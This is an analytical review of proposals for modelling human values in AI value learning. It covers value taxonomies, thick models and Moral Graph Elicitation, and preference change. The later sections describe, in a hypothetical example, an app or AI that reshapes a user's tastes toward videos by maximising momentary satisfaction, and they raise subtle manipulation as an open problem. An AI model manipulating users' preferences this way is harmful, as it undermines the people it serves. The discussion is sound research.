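Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had already criticized the standard theory for treating preferences as units without internal structure, which makes it hard to describe a person whose desires conflict, such as an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. In a test called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays, one holding five treats and the other two, and receives the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences directly from their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

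A learner can avoid this conclusion if it has a model of mistakes, like the one Evans and colleagues used for the walker tempted by doughnuts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a general model called *resource rationality*, which assumes that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. If Ana buys the same lunch every day, she may just be avoiding the effort of planning, so her habit is weak evidence of her tastes. A choice she has thought about for longer is better evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this model may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. The model does count against a planner that always acts against its own wishes, but only by assuming that people are broadly sensible, which is another normative assumption.

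Sotala's distinction between wanting and liking is harder to accommodate. They involve distinct processes in the brain, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. If Ana craves crisps that she no longer enjoys, someone has to decide whether her reward function should represent what she wants or what she likes.

Sotala's best example concerns new situations. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land, up to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, it was unclear whether landowners could forbid flights. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed right because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. To work this out, a learner would have needed to know why people wanted unlimited ownership, not only that they preferred it.

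Sotala proposes that values are concepts with feelings attached. The concepts group situations in which a person has been rewarded before, and the feelings encode an estimate of future rewards. These feelings can spread, so someone assaulted on a street may come to dread the thought of walking there. An AI would find a person's sources of reward, map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and then use the map to rank outcomes. Preferences are thus an output of the model, but they could also be used to test it. If the map ranks soup above curry, but Ana reliably chooses curry and nothing suggests that she is making a mistake, the map must be wrong.

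Sotala acknowledges that his proposal isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, which was one of his complaints about utility functions. He calls his focus on liking a preliminary conjecture.

Gordon Worley, another alignment researcher, likewise wants to model the process that produces both preferences and behaviour. He argues that people are confused about what human values are and couldn't check an AI's claim to have worked them out. His best guess is that values are *valence*, the positive or negative quality of a feeling, and that valence arises as the brain minimises errors in its predictions. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has yet built a learning system on it. One critic accepted that the brain may compute something like valence but denied that this is what people mean by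 values.

Shah agrees about the confusion but doubts that alignment requires resolving it. He and his friends don't understand human values either, yet his friends are more or less aligned with him, and he thinks superintelligent AI systems like them would be broadly fine. Worley replied that friends seem aligned only because they lack the power to make small differences matter. He argued that a friend who became ten times as intelligent might do great harm, as some well-meaning dictators have. Shah answered that Worley had asserted this without arguing for it. He also doubted that modeling what produces values is easier than modeling the values themselves, since he finds people much easier to model than evolution.

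The experiments on over-optimisation give Worley some support, because they show that errors in a learned score can become serious when a system optimises hard. But a friend doesn't maximise a fixed score, so the question is whether powerful AI systems will behave more like friends or more like score maximisers. A better theory of valence would not answer that question.

### Fairness in an app

Osman and d’Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, take a different approach and define values so that a program can check them. A *value taxonomy* is

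V = (N, E, I),

where N is a set of nodes, E a set of arrows from general nodes to more specific ones, and I a function that gives nodes a number for their importance. The arrows can't form loops. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness". Others are properties that a program can test, and these appear only at the bottom.

Their main example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a group of single parents in Barcelona, fairness meant that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. That didn't suit a community that supports older people, who should feel free to ask without volunteering. There, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy includes both meanings:

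- Fairness
  - Reciprocity, as balanced give and take
    - Property 1 compares a member's requests with her offers of help.
    - Property 2 compares her requests with the times others chose her to help.
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour: property 3 checks whether tasks are spread evenly.
    - Fitting reward: no property yet.

Each community sets its own importance for the properties, from −1 for a value it strongly opposes to 1 for one it strongly supports. The importance of a general node is the average of the nodes directly below it. The alignment score then multiplies each property's importance by how well a community satisfies it, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties. If properties 1 and 3 have importance 1 and 0.5, and the community satisfies them to degree 0.5 and 0.9, the score is

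(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

Osman and d'Inverno made up these inputs, so the figure illustrates the method without showing that members would agree with it. If we include property 2 with an importance of zero, the formula makes us divide by three, so the score oddly falls to 0.32 although nothing relevant has changed. Dividing by the total importance would avoid this.

Property 1 has a worse problem. The paper defines it as a ratio of requests to offers greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with this ratio. A member who asks for help twenty times and offers it twice therefore counts as fairer than one who does the reverse, which is the opposite of what the text describes. Dividing offers by requests instead fixes this. Such an error is easy to find in an exact definition, but a program would apply the definition as written.

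The app exists, and its users supplied the first two meanings of fairness. Learning a taxonomy from data is future work, and for now engineers have to write the properties. Narrow preferences could supply the importance numbers. In a related project at a Barcelona hospital, three doctors agreed that justice mattered most, followed by avoiding harm, respect for patients' autonomy and doing good. The doctors were comparing values, and Osman and d'Inverno note that a program can convert such a ranking into numbers.

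### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to preferences on similar grounds. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and her preference ordering is the same in both cases. They are just as critical of values written as plain text. The instruction "be helpful" does not specify whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

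They propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value or a norm without deciding which ones people should hold, much as a grammar restricts sentences without deciding what people say. They describe four kinds of restriction:

- A value must have the right subject or form. Getting rich, for example, wouldn't count if someone wants money only for the sake of something else.
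- It must have a connection to real practice, as when a community actually accepts a norm.
- It must pass some basic test of fitness, such as helping people with different interests to live together.
- It must improve on an earlier value, perhaps by correcting an omission. If honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first.

These restrictions define a family of models that has no single formal definition. The most concrete example is Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could consult trusted mentors with more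 life experience. The method records what people pay attention to as their values. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest.

Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that people will accept the method. It is weaker evidence that the interviews found values people already held, since a conversation with a language model could also have changed them. It is not yet known whether such values can reliably guide an AI in ways its users would endorse, and Edelman and colleagues call the whole approach "still mostly theoretical".

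Moral Graph Elicitation also centres on a narrow kind of judgement. People judge which of two values is wiser in one situation, so a learner could treat each answer much like a comparison between two dinners.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, also from 2026, mainly calls for a model rather than offering one. It asks researchers to state whether they think there is one basic value or several, whether values are measurable, and how they depend on culture. Its survey may overstate how much the field relies on preferences. The reviewers started with four influential papers, including the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons and two on training language models with human feedback, and then selected from the papers that cited them, so their sample would naturally contain many papers about preferences. The survey also associates utility theory with the view that there is only one basic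 value, but a common scale shows only how someone makes trade-offs. Ana may pay two euros more for a better curry without valuing money and curry for the same reason.

### Preferences as evidence

A defender of the narrow approach can accept most of this criticism. Preferences can be evidence about values without being identical to them. Suppose the program asks Ana whether it may read her brother's messages if he could never find out, and then whether it may read them with his permission. Her answers tell us something about her reasons. "No" followed by "yes" suggests that his consent matters to her, while "yes" to the first question suggests that she was only afraid of discovery. Each question varies one thing and is as narrow as a question about two curries.

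Edelman and colleagues have a strong reply, which is that a designer has to know which of infinitely many possible comparisons to ask about. To find out whether Ana values integrity, a designer might ask her about telling an unkind truth or keeping a promise under pressure, but only someone who already understands integrity would think to ask. This shows that a learner needs some grasp of values from the start, though that grasp may not need to be formal, since a designer's ordinary understanding may be enough to choose useful questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply an approximate understanding of such concepts, which a more structured model of decisions would then use.

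No one has yet shown that the richer models can be learned. Score functions trained on raters' comparisons predict new comparisons much better than guessing, and none of the richer models has a comparable result. *Constructive Alignment* similarly criticizes *Full-Stack Alignment* as largely descriptive because it gives no mechanism for training a system. Most of these proposals are recent, so this may change.

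Extra structure also creates ambiguity. The three-stage model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues faces a version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with planners and rewards. Ana may refuse to have the messages read because she rates the plan as very dishonest, because she gives honesty a lot of weight, or because she made a mistake when deciding. A learner cannot tell which from her refusal alone, so it would need separate evidence about each stage.

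### When preferences change

The reply is weaker when the person changes, especially if the AI helped to change her. *Constructive Alignment* models this by treating preferences as part of the situation that an AI affects. Each step starts with a world state x, preferences θ and beliefs b. The AI takes an action a, and designers choose m, the way options are presented. All five affect the next x, θ and b. Preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Each layer may be a utility function, so the framework can include a narrow preference model directly. The paper reports no experiments.

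Suppose Ana spends her evenings cooking, which is worth 6 to her, while watching short videos is worth 4. An app starts to fill her evenings with videos, and after ten evenings her tastes change, so that videos are worth 8 and cooking only 1. If she keeps cooking instead, her tastes stay as they were. Over 100 evenings, the totals are:

| Preferences used to judge each course | Cooking every evening | Videos every evening |
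|---|---|---|
| Ana's at the start | 600 | 400 |
| Ana's on each evening | 600 | 760 |
| Ana's at the end of that course | 600 | 800 |

A program that maximises her satisfaction evening by evening will therefore change her tastes. Once it has, the logistic rule predicts that she will choose videos over cooking 99.9% of the time, and a learner that only starts observing her then will infer a very strong preference for videos. But if she says she wishes she had never started watching them, a program fitted to those choices will wrongly give her evenings of videos.

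Always using her earliest preferences would be no better. If she joined a choir instead of watching the videos, the choir might be worth 4 to her at first and 8 after ten rehearsals, while cooking again fell to 1. The numbers would be the same as for the videos, but she would be glad she had joined, so her starting preferences would give the wrong answer.

*Constructive Alignment* summarises work by Carroll and colleagues, according to which existing methods favour different moments. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences that demonstrations reveal, recommender systems favour engagement in the moment, and RLHF favours later judgements. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function. If doing nothing leaves Ana cooking, this rule rejects the videos, because they score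 400 under her starting preferences and cooking scores 600. It rejects the choir for the same reason.

The narrow approach can include questions about the change itself. If Ana compares a life in which she joined the choir with one in which she didn't, and does the same for the videos, her answers can distinguish the two cases. These are still pairwise comparisons, though much harder ones than curry against soup. But they fail to distinguish the cases if the videos also remove her regret, because she would then endorse the videos just as she endorses the choir. Asking her beforehand is not a complete solution, because people sometimes dread a change they later have good reason to welcome.

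*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how an AI may change a person. The AI should not create lasting conflict between her layers of preference, lead her to a life she later rejects, shift her preferences too far or too fast, or increase the factual errors behind them. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. The second limit would apply to the videos only if she still regrets them.

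The limit on shifting her preferences has a different problem: if shifts are measured against no intervention, any limit that blocks the videos also blocks the choir. In both cases, her values for cooking and the other activity move from (6, 4) to (1, 8), a distance of √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4. The paper allows other baselines, such as a human tutor in education. If an ordinary choirmaster would have changed Ana's tastes just as much, the AI has added nothing to the change. But by the same reasoning, the app would also be acceptable if other video apps would have had the same effect, so someone has to decide which baselines are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that choices like this involve normative commitments.

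The other models suggest questions that a learner cannot answer from Ana's choices. A learner using Sotala's distinction would ask whether she enjoys the videos or merely craves them. One using a thick model might ask what she pays attention to when she chooses them, and whether her new values correct something missing from the old ones. These are sensible questions, but an AI that asks them can also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues consider it an open problem to tell whether an AI is helping someone think about her values or subtly manipulating her.

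How much this matters depends on the program's influence. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that simpler models of preference may be adequate for systems with limited and temporary influence. For example, a planner that suggests one dinner a week can probably rely on what Ana preferred last month. But if an app fills all her evenings, it has helped to produce her latest choices, so it can't treat them as independent evidence of what she wants.
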